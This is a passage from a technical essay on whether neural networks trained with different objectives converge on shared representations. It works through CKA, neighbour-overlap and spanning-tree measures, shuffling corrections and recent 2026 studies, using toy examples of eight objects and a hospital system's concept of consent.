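In a simple example, eight objects cover every combination of two shapes, two colours and two weights. Shape is +1 for cubes and −1 for balls, colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and weight is +1 for heavy and −1 for light. Each attribute then averages zero over the eight objects, and knowing one attribute doesn't help to guess another.

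A classifier that labels objects as "cube" or "ball" needs a single number, the shape $s$. A contrastive learner has to match two views of the same object. The colour $c$ changes at random between the views, so only the shape and the weight $w$ help, and the learner needs $(s, w)$. A reconstructor has to reproduce the whole object, so it needs $(s, c, w)$.

Suppose that each network stores exactly what it needs, all at equal strength. Let $X$ be the classifier's table of vectors, with eight rows and one column, and $Y$ the reconstructor's, with eight rows and three columns. Each column has a squared length of 8 and is at right angles to the other attributes, so

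$$Y^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix} 8 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^{\top}X = 8, \qquad Y^{\top}Y = 8\,I_3$$

where $I_3$ is the three-by-three identity matrix. The linear CKA between the two networks is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{8^2}{8 \cdot 8\sqrt{3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58$$

Now train a second contrastive learner on views in which the weight changes instead of the colour. It keeps shape and colour, while the first one keeps shape and weight. They have only shape in common, and

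$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{8^2}{8\sqrt{2} \cdot 8\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If one network stores $p$ attributes, the other stores $q$, and they share $r$, the score is $r/\sqrt{pq}$. The two contrastive learners were trained on the same objects to minimize the same formula, and differed only in which attribute changed between the views.

The shape classifier gives a red cube and a blue cube the same vector, so a linear probe for colour would do no better than chance. Making the classifier larger wouldn't help, because its objective still wouldn't reward encoding colour. This is a problem for the capacity hypothesis, which depends on different objectives having similar optima.

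Real networks don't store exactly the information they need at equal strength. How much they differ from the example depends on what training does to information the objective doesn't require.

### Changes that training teaches a network to ignore

In the first contrastive learner, any trace of colour in the representation makes two views of the same object less similar, which raises the loss. Contrastive training therefore teaches the model to discard colour. Researchers call the result invariance, meaning that the representation stays the same when the colour changes. The classifier's loss, by contrast, does not depend on whether colour is represented.

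*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, measured the effect. In one test, the researchers added random quarter-turns to the views, then trained a small network to predict from the vectors how far each picture had been turned. Using vectors from the layer where the contrastive loss applies, the network was right 25.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

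Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, ran a similar test on another contrastive method, using the layers that users normally keep. A linear classifier could tell which way up a picture was 61.1% of the time, but only 43.3% when the network was trained with rotated views. They point out that the standard colour changes also have a drawback, because colour matters for telling bird species apart. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) confirmed that the more strongly training altered the colours, the less colour information the network retained.

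*Learning by Shifting* (2026), which applies contrastive training to time series, still treats the choice of views as the most important design decision, because it determines what the network must ignore. But the invariance is seldom complete. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that developers who wanted a network to ignore colour could convert every picture to greyscale. They don't, because many later tasks need colour, yet they still shift hues during training. Invariance therefore can't fully explain why shifting hues works.

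### Differences that disappear within a class

Supervised training can also lose distinctions. Late in training, a classifier may merge beagles and terriers if both are labeled "dog". This is the neural collapse described earlier, which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) first reported. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) makes clear that neural collapse is defined on the examples a network trained on, and new examples may not collapse in the same way.

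Training can erase a distinction that is present in the data, even when keeping it would not raise the loss. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* They study a supervised form of contrastive training, which pulls together all examples with the same label. Their example is pictures of cats and dogs, some of them fluffy. For a simple linear model, they prove that some solutions with the lowest possible loss still separate fluffy dogs from smooth ones in new pictures. The solution with the smallest weights doesn't, and gradient descent tends towards such simple solutions. In their simulations, the model learned the subclasses early and then unlearned them.

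The example of the eight objects changes the task. What happens if only the loss function changes? Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained the same architecture on the same labelled photographs with nine different losses. They measured how tightly each network packed its classes by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}$$

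where $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between two pictures of the same class and $\bar{d}_{\text{total}}$ the average over all pairs. A value near 1 means that pictures of a class have nearly identical vectors.

Class separation, measured by $R^2$, was 0.35 with the usual supervised loss and 0.85 with squared error. The two networks were almost equally accurate on the original task, at 77.0% and 77.2%, so testing them only on that task would not have distinguished them. The researchers then froze both networks and trained a linear classifier on each one's vectors to identify car models. The classifier was right 60.3% of the time with the first network and 15.3% with the second. Squared error was the extreme case, but across the nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average accuracy on new tasks (rank correlation −0.93).

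Now suppose the hospital's scheduling system learned from records labelled "consent form signed". A patient who signed freely and one who signed under sedation have the same label. The loss doesn't reward the network for distinguishing them, and a long training run might remove any distinction it had learned.

### Features that are easy to learn

A better label might not be enough, because training favours one feature over another even when the objective rewards both. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used pictures that, much like the eight objects, vary independently in shape, texture and colour, and trained each network to name one of these attributes. That attribute became easier to read from the network's vectors than from those of an untrained network. The other two became harder to read, though they could still be read more accurately than chance.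 Under representational similarity analysis, networks trained on different attributes resembled an untrained network more than they resembled each other.

In another of their experiments, two cues predicted the label. One was correct 90% of the time but required combining several inputs, while the other was correct 80% of the time and easy to read. The network relied mainly on the easy one. A signature is also an easy cue, and whether the patient understood the procedure is a harder one. If the two nearly always occur together, a network could learn to rely on the signature even though the label it trained on was real consent.

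In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition between cues by training networks to report two features separately. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were switched on. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the vectors. Its share even grew while the network was mastering the hard one. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it, so the order of training affects the vectors in a way that test scores don't show.

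Similarity scores can change a great deal when a network stores some attributes more strongly than others. If the reconstructor of the eight objects stores shape at three times the scale of colour and weight, its CKA with the shape classifier rises from 0.58 to $9/\sqrt{83}$, or about 0.99, even though the classifier still lacks colour and weight. Lampinen and colleagues found the same kind of distortion in trained networks. Two networks that both computed hard features could score as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features.

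The tendency to learn easy features doesn't clearly support either side. If most objectives reward some of the same easy features, networks could come to resemble each other by learning them, roughly as the simplicity bias hypothesis predicts. But which features are easy depends on the learner. In one set of experiments, a common type of vision network with shortcuts between layers represented shape more strongly than colour, even though it learned colour first, while networks without the shortcuts favoured colour.

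### Learning from the same record

According to the second version of the training-first view, today's models may agree because they learn from the same human-made data, much as two students who have read the same textbook will agree about history whether or not the book is right. People decide what to photograph and which words to put in the caption, such as "taxi" for a picture of a taxi. A network can learn the human way of sorting street scenes from these captioned photos, even if nothing about the streets themselves requires sorting them that way.

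Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) say in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the broad agreement between image models and text models is to be expected because their internet training data overlap. They don't test this claim, which would require training similar models on data with little in common. Still, similar training data could explain most of the evidence for convergence, including the match between the English and French models, whose training texts came from people who write about much the same things.

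If concepts come from the training data, a language model will probably acquire something close to the human concept of consent, because people have written so much about it. But a system that learns from operating-theatre logs of times, rooms and outcomes, or by trial and error from reward, may never encounter whether someone consented in a form it could learn from.

### Each creature in its own world

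The idea that a learner's circumstances determine its concepts predates neural networks. In 1934, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll and Georg Kriszat argued that every organism lives in its own perceptual environment, or *Umwelt*. As Koepke and colleagues describe it, a tick lives in a world of thermal gradients and a bat in a world of echoes, and these worlds may overlap very little. The psychologist James Gibson argued in 1979 that perception depends on what an organism can do in its environment. For example, a chair is something to sit on for a person but not for a fish.

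An animal that could see the eight objects but not lift them would learn their shape and colour, while one that handled them in the dark would learn their shape and weight. These are the same two representations that had a CKA of 0.5, but here the animals' senses, rather than the choice of views, determine which properties are learned. Neither animal is wrong about the objects, and getting better at what they do wouldn't make their representations more alike.

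*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* applies this kind of argument to advanced AI. It argues that reality can be divided up in many ways, and that people's needs and brains influence which way they choose. For objects such as dogs and tables, the features people use may be the best way to recognize them, so a more capable system would have no reason to abandon the human concept. But people have replaced the basic concepts of physics several times, and a system more capable than people might replace them again. In that case greater capability would make concepts diverge, whereas the Platonic hypothesis predicts that they converge.

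The essay's last group is concepts that people invent for a purpose. Nobody would sort pieces of wood into pawns and bishops if chess didn't exist. A learner that doesn't play chess, and never has to predict people who do, has no use for the concept of a pawn. Consent depends partly on rules that people made, so the concept of consent may resemble the concept of a pawn more than the concept of a dog does.

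### What survives a narrow objective

The best reply to the objective version is that networks keep far more information than their objectives require. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the labels of ten classes of small photographs in pairs, so that aeroplanes shared a label with dogs, and cats with ships. When they trained a network on the five merged labels, its representations of the photographs collapsed into five clusters, as usual. But each cluster contained two smaller ones that corresponded to the original classes. The researchers separated these with a clustering method and trained a linear classifier on the result. It identified the ten original classes in new photographs with over 93% accuracy, about as accurate as ordinary training with all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after a thousand passes through the training data.

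This is strong evidence against the idea that a network discards whatever its labels ignore. The test was easy, however, because a cat and a ship differ in almost everything visible, while two signatures might differ only in a note about medication. Yang and colleagues also did the reverse, splitting each class in two at random. The network first formed ten clusters, which matched what the pictures showed. It later formed twenty, which matched the labels, so training had produced groups on the training data that reflected no real difference in the world.

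Training objectives mostly affect a network's final layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that their nine losses produced clearly different representations only in about the last third of the layers. In SimCLR, rotation could not be read where the loss applied, but it could be read 67.6% of the time just before the small output network that training adds on top. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) found that contrastive and supervised networks were similar in their middle layers and diverged at the end.

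Fine-tuning, which continues training all the weights on a new task, is weaker evidence for the reply than it seems. The two networks that scored 60.3% and 15.3% on cars reached 91.3% and 91.4% after fine-tuning. But in the SimCLR paper, a larger network that started from random weights also reached 91.3% on cars, so fine-tuning may teach the distinction from scratch. The evidence from the middle layers is better, although information there affects what a system does only if the later layers use it.

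A defender of the world-first view can also object that the eight objects' attributes are independent by design, while attributes in the real world tend to go together. If any two of the three attributes matched in 90% of objects, the CKA between the shape classifier and the reconstructor would be $\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.8^2)/3}$, or about 0.87 instead of 0.58, and the classifier's vector would be enough to guess an object's colour correctly 90% of the time.

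Structure of this kind can produce classes that the training objective doesn't specify. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) observes that altered views of two different cars often look much the same. A contrastive learner that matches each car with its own views will therefore also represent the two cars similarly, and it can form a cluster of cars without being given the label "car".

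The correlation doesn't hold for the remaining 10% of objects, though, and these are the cases where it would matter most. For them, the classifier has only the shape to go by. The patient who signed under sedation is a case of this kind. So networks with different objectives will probably agree about typical cases, but the reply gives much less reason to expect agreement about unusual ones.

### Agreement without human text

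If the shared-data version is right, models that don't learn from human text and photographs should not agree. The molecular models in the previous section are evidence against this, since captions didn't teach most of them how to sort molecules. But people chose which molecules went into the datasets, so the models weren't fully independent of human choices. Koepke and colleagues themselves cite research by Dravid and others on "Rosetta neurons", units that respond to similar visual concepts in vision models with different architectures, tasks and training data. This shows that models can agree without training on exactly the same pictures, though people presumably took most of those pictures too.

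Besides, the human record isn't arbitrary. Unrelated languages all have a word for dogs, most likely because dogs resemble each other more than they resemble anything else. If so, learning from human text is one way the world shapes a model's concepts, and it makes little sense to treat the world and the record as rival explanations.

An experiment could separate the two for dogs, for instance by training a network on footage from cameras that no person aimed and checking whether it still groups dogs together. There seems to be no equivalent experiment for consent, since any data about consent are data about people.

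## Whether similarity scores can show that two models share concepts

Suppose two developers each build a scheduling system for the hospital, and the two systems have a CKA similarity score of 0.9 on a thousand case notes. Does this show that the systems share a concept of consent? Much of the evidence for convergence consists of similarity scores like this one, including the neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues measured between pictures and captions. In 2026, four research groups re-examined those measurements, using many of the same models, and disagreed about what the models have in common.

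### Correcting for chance

Two unrelated representations can have a CKA well above zero. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that wide models score higher by chance. If the vectors of two unrelated models each spread evenly over 20 dimensions, their expected CKA on 1,024 inputs is about 0.02. With 200 dimensions, it is about 0.2. Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem, because its chance level is about 1% regardless of width.

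Deeper models also score higher by chance. Nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, and the best of 768 scores will be above average even if all of them are noise. More capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so these effects could be mistaken for convergence.

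Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling. They pair each picture with a random caption instead of its own, repeat all the layer comparisons and record the best score. After many shuffles they set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

A raw CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

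Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Without it, CKA rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. With it, the correlation fell to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after the correction. The models' representations therefore seem to match in which inputs are close together, but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

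### Ten neighbours out of fifteen million

The result that survived depends on comparing ten neighbours regardless of the collection's size. In a larger collection, an input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so comparing them tests a finer distinction.

Suppose a vision model is given 1,100 photographs of dogs, 11 for each of 100 breeds, and a language model is given their captions. Both models put each breed in its own cluster. Any beagle's ten nearest neighbours are then the other ten beagles in both models, so the overlap is 1. If the collection grows to 110,000 photographs, 1,100 of each breed, the ten nearest neighbours come from 1,099 other beagles. Suppose they are the closest matches in pose in the vision model, and the closest matches in the place the caption mentions in the language model. If pose and place are unrelated, the expected overlap falls to $10/1{,}099$, or about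 0.009, although neither model has changed. Comparing 1,099 neighbours instead of ten brings it back to 1.

Koepke and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They looked for neighbours of the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures in larger and larger collections. With ten neighbours, the overlap between a standard vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. When they instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the overlap hardly changed. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they conclude that Huh and colleagues, and later Gröger and colleagues, had measured agreement about broad categories.

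Pairs of models with the same kind of input, such as two language models, kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the test is not so strict that every pair fails it. With ten neighbours among a million items, better language models no longer resembled the vision model more, though they still did when the comparison covered 1% of the collection. When Koepke and colleagues measured capability by reasoning benchmarks, recent language models resembled the vision model less than the trend among older ones predicted, even on the original 1,024 pictures. The trend partly continued when they used two benchmarks closer to next-word prediction.

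Short captions could lower the agreement, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this with machine-written captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length but stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Vision–language pairs then reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models on CKA, but only 51–58% on RSA, which takes the full ordering of similarities into account. Within single classes of object, however, the RSA figure was 77–85%, so the agreement can't be only about broad categories.

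### Links without lengths

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain a disagreement between the two. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. For $n$ inputs, each model's tree has $n - 1$ links, and the score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. After the shuffling correction, this score rose with capability, as neighbour overlap did.

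They then required the lengths to match as well. A link that both models share, with lengths $d_A$ and $d_B$ relative to each model's overall scale, counts for

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \log d_A - \log d_B \rvert}{\eta}\right)$$

With $\eta = 1$, a link that is twice as long in one model as in the other has a weight of 0.5. With $\eta = 0.01$, a 1% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.37. As the requirement became stricter, the alignment weakened and the trend flattened for both neighbours and trees. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

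Two systems may not need matching distances to share a concept. Whether a system places the sedated patient's signature closer to no consent than to consent depends only on which of the two distances is smaller.

### Tests of different strength

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies conflict mainly because their tests differ in strength. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every set of neighbours and on the spanning tree. None of these implications holds in reverse, and neither the neighbours nor the tree determines the other. In its idealized form, the Platonic hypothesis is that models agree on all distances, which is the strongest criterion, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest.

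Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim of convergence can't be true or false until someone specifies which differences between representations to ignore. Ignoring every reversible linear change makes convergence nearly trivial for wide networks, as the proof by Kornblith and colleagues implies. If exact distances have to match, models with different widths and objectives generally won't count as having converged.

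In response to Koepke and colleagues, Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to the change of scale. The median overlap between vision and language models, measured with ten neighbours, fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Comparing 100 neighbours gave nearly the same scores as comparing ten when both made up the same share of their collections.

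This explains why the overlap falls, but the size of the fall depends on which models are compared. In their data, each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap by about a third for vision–language pairs, by 14% for pairs of vision models, and by less than 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random starting weights. Models that agreed about fine distinctions would keep their overlap at a finer scale, so the conclusion that vision and language models don't agree about them seems right.

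Comparing spanning trees adds little to comparing nearest neighbours ($k = 1$). Every tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this sharing increased with model size.

Their most important reply concerns the shuffling correction, because it could remove real convergence. The threshold follows the layer with the highest chance score, which need not be the layer where the models are most alike. For example, let a small model have a best CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, and a large one a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. The correction turns a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 into a fall from 0.25 to 0.17. In four families of language models, the correlation between size and CKA with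 vision models changed as follows:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance, CKA still rose with size in all four families after the correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

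But their own results also show that these trends are fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each contributed only three sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend. Correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. Huh and colleagues limit extreme values before they rescale the vectors. Without this step, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Trends that a routine preprocessing choice can reverse are weak evidence for either side.

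Shi and colleagues also prove that a change of loss function can lower CKA without changing which inputs are closer than which. They study two contrastive losses in an idealized setting with unlimited data. If one learner puts two inputs at squared distance $D$, the other puts them at

$$g(D) = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where $t$ is a constant in the loss. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, but CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners receive.

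The differences between real models go beyond this, so they disagree on some comparisons of the form "this is closer to that". After Shi and colleagues matched the overall scale and offset of the distances in pretrained vision and language models, allowing any further stretching that preserves the order of the distances explained only about a tenth of a percent more of the difference.

### What an untrained network scores

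Shuffling shows how much similarity to expect from unrelated representations, but not whether the rest comes from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with random weights in place of the trained ones. Average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435.

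Untrained networks of similar design respond alike to the same problem even though they have no concepts, so a high similarity score alone can't establish that two models share concepts. The shuffling correction wouldn't help, because the similarity between untrained networks is real. Usama and Chang infer that training drives models apart from a common starting point, which goes beyond their evidence. The score could also fall while training replaced similarity that comes from the architecture with similarity that comes from learning. The experiment that moved the vector for "France" from one language model to another is much less exposed to this problem, because an untrained recipient could not answer "Paris".

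Usama and Chang also found that trained models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), except in mathematics. The materials models in the earlier section likewise became more alike on molecules they couldn't handle. Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained on one model to predict whether its answer would be correct was right 66% of the time on other models, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the information the probe relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the problems tested. They conclude that the shared information plays almost no part in producing answers, but the probe had found little information to remove.

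Architecture may affect some measures more than others. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three language models that read text from left to right had a higher CKA with each other than with a model that reads in both directions. Neighbour overlap did not show this difference. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

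CKA has another weakness that matters more for concepts. According to *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), it mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual inputs, and the categories dominate the score whenever the inputs are varied. In that study, the vision models with the least capacity had the highest CKA, perhaps because they could represent only the categories. Disagreements between architectures became visible when the study used only pictures of dog breeds.

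The eight objects from the previous section show how large the effect can be. If the two contrastive learners store shape at three times the scale of their other attribute, their CKA rises from 0.5 to $81/82$, or about 0.99. On the four cubes alone, shape doesn't vary, so one learner represents only differences in weight and the other only differences in colour. These differences are unrelated, so the CKA is 0. The two systems at the hospital could likewise reach 0.9 by separating surgery notes from dentistry notes in the same way, even if they represented consent in unrelated ways.

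### What a representation is about

Even a perfect similarity score would leave open what the models represent. Suppose a network enters some state whenever it sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs, and the network is mistaken about the horse, or it could represent "dog or badly lit horse", and the network is right both times. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between models can't solve it, because two networks could share both the state and the ambiguity about what it represents.

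One family of answers, called teleosemantics, ties what a state represents to its function. Landau and Keren find the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version most useful for AI. In his version, a state can acquire a function through learning as well as evolution, and what it represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. To identify what a state represents, researchers therefore have to trace what later parts of the network do with it, which comparing kernels does not do.

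Landau and Keren accept that the Platonic hypothesis could still be true as a claim about shared statistical structure. They object to the conclusion that models are recovering the structure of reality. But the weaker claim isn't enough to show that models share our concept of consent, because two scheduling systems could have identical vectors that track signatures instead. Unusual cases can show which one the vectors track, just as a well-lit horse would test the supposed dog detector.

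### Same behaviour, different representations

Conversely, models that behave identically can have very different representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing a colour for every position. Users selected the pictures they liked, and the program made mutated copies. Nobody set a target, and one of the pictures that emerged was a skull.

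Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two networks' final pictures look the same. Each neuron has a value at every position in the picture, so the researchers could also draw each neuron's values as an image. In the Picbreeder network, the skull's left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists through the later ones, and changing a single weight can open or close the mouth. The images from the network trained by gradient descent are a patchwork with no symmetry until the final layer, and changing any of its weights distorts the skull in no clearly meaningful way.

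The trained network might contain the same tidy features along directions that don't line up with single neurons. To check, Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation and moved the weights in random directions, but they still found disorder. They call this a fractured entangled representation, fractured because separate mechanisms handle what should be one concept, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesize that training towards a single fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large models.

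The evidence for large models is limited. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues concede that such errors become subtle or disappear in larger models, but say the fracture could persist internally. If it never affects behaviour, behavioural tests can't confirm or refute it. The skull comparison also changes several things at once, because Picbreeder uses a different search method from ordinary training, relies on human taste and has no target.

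Still, a fractured concept would matter if someone tried to correct it. A model might use one mechanism for consent to surgery and another for consent to sharing medical records, and pass every test of both. Further training on surgical cases could leave its judgments about records unchanged. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as two representations being equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

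Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically how loosely behaviour constrains representations. They study networks with two linear layers, which turn an input $x$ into a hidden vector $W_1x$ and then into an output $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)$$

so changing the first layer by $Q$ and undoing the change in the second leaves every output the same. The similarities between hidden vectors stay the same only if $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

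Suppose three inputs have the hidden vectors $A = (1, 1)$, $B = (1, -1)$ and $C = (-1, 1)$. The cosine similarity of $A$ with each of the others is 0. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the vectors to $(10, 1)$, $(10, -1)$ and $(-10, 1)$. $A$ now has a similarity of 0.98 with $B$ and −0.98 with $C$, but the network's outputs are unchanged.

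Braun and colleagues rearranged a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits so that its hidden activity on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while its answers on the training set stayed the same. Two networks can also have identical hidden vectors but produce different outputs, because their final layers can differ.

Why, then, do trained networks so often resemble each other? In linear networks, neither accuracy on new data nor tolerance of noisy inputs forces them to. Tolerance of noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with

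$$\lVert W_1X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert_F^2$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, and all the networks that make this sum as small as possible have the same similarities between inputs. In the example, the stretched neuron's activity is ten times as large, so a small error in its outgoing weight does ten times as much damage. Gradient descent often favours small weights, which may be why ordinary networks don't contain elephants.

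Shi and colleagues found a similar dependence on the training method in linear networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs passed their tests for matching neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite amount of data. With the penalty, pairs matched reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples. Similarity between two models therefore partly reflects how they were trained. Models with different representations may also still make the same judgments.

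### Choosing a test for a shared concept

If the hospital only wants to know whether both systems contain the information that separates consent from its absence, a linear probe is a better test than a similarity score. Stretching the vectors, as in the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, can greatly change their similarities without removing this information.

The choice of cases matters at least as much as the choice of similarity score in testing whether the systems treat the same cases as alike. A useful set would contain only signed notes that differ in whether the patient was sedated, under pressure or badly informed. At a layer chosen in advance, the researcher could check whether both systems put the same notes closest together and whether they agree more than untrained copies do. CKA on a mixed set of notes is a much weaker test, because broad differences between the notes can dominate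 the score.

Neither kind of test shows how the systems would decide new cases, so the hospital has to compare those decisions directly. If the hospital also wants to know whether correcting a mistake about surgery would carry over to medical records, it has to make the correction and then test cases about records.

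## Comparing models trained on labels, on matched views and on prediction

Few researchers have trained the same network design on the same dataset with different objectives, although this is the cleanest way to find out how much the objective matters.

### Two objectives in one network

In 2021, Grigg and colleagues trained six copies of a standard vision network, ResNet-50, on small photographs in ten classes. Three copies learned from the labels and three learned with the contrastive method SimCLR. The two groups had similar middle layers, as measured by CKA, but their last few layers differed.

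Each block in a ResNet computes a correction and adds it to the running total from earlier blocks. This running total is the network's representation at that point. After the first few layers, the corrections differed a lot between the two methods, but the running totals stayed similar until late in the network.

Two tests show what happened in the final layers. In the first, the researchers altered each test photograph in two ways and measured how similarly each layer represented the two versions. With SimCLR, the match improved with depth, especially in the final layers. In the supervised networks, it got worse until the last group of layers, where it recovered slightly. In the second test, the researchers compared the similarities between images in each layer with the similarities between their class labels. This match improved with depth under both objectives, but in the supervised networks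 it rose sharply in the final layers.

Networks trained to ignore crops and colour changes also learned to separate the ten classes, but networks trained on the classes didn't learn to ignore those alterations. The first finding supports the world-first view, because SimCLR trains without labels. However, the classes were very easy to tell apart, and the supervised networks had trained with weaker alterations, so their training did less to make them ignore strong ones.

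Linear probes for the ten classes also kept improving up to the last layer under both objectives, even where the representations were diverging. The networks therefore shared the classes throughout, in the weakest sense of sharing a concept, though they represented different pictures as similar.

### Sixty-four models and twenty-three datasets

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* covers far more models. Its title refers to how consistent the similarities between models are across datasets, which is easy to misread as how similar the models are. For each of 23 image datasets, Ciernik and colleagues computed the similarity (CKA) between every two of their 64 vision models. They then tested whether pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset, such as photographs of flowers, were also relatively similar on another, such as medical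 scans. The correlation between the similarities on two datasets averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between image-text and supervised models.

The objective therefore affects how consistent the similarities are from dataset to dataset. This does not show that each objective produces its own concepts. If three models had CKA scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with each other on every dataset, their similarities would be perfectly consistent, but the models would have little in common. The image-text models were the most alike, but the similarities among the self-supervised models were more consistent across datasets.

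Other results in the study relate more directly to the training objective. When the researchers mapped the models by similarity, the image-text models formed one cluster and most self-supervised models formed another. Models did not cluster by architecture or size. However, differences in training data could explain these clusters as well as the objective could. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and none of them were trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, or its smaller version, ImageNet-1k. All the models trained on ImageNet-21k were supervised.

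Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so the features transfer badly to pictures without those categories. Another explanation they mention is that the layer they recorded for self-supervised models may lie further from the training task than the layers they recorded for the others. The ResNet-50 result makes this plausible, since its last layers were the ones that fitted the objective.

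They also tested the idea that good models converge. On ImageNet-1k, which covers many kinds of object, many pairs of models were both accurate but had quite different representations. On datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers, there were no such pairs. A varied dataset may allow several strategies, since a model can recognize a boat partly by the water around it, while there are fewer ways to tell one flower from another. If so, how similar successful models are depends on which distinctions a test requires them to make.

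### What 162 vision models have in common

An overall similarity score doesn't show which concepts two models share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) therefore broke each of 162 models into 50 parts that they could compare one by one.

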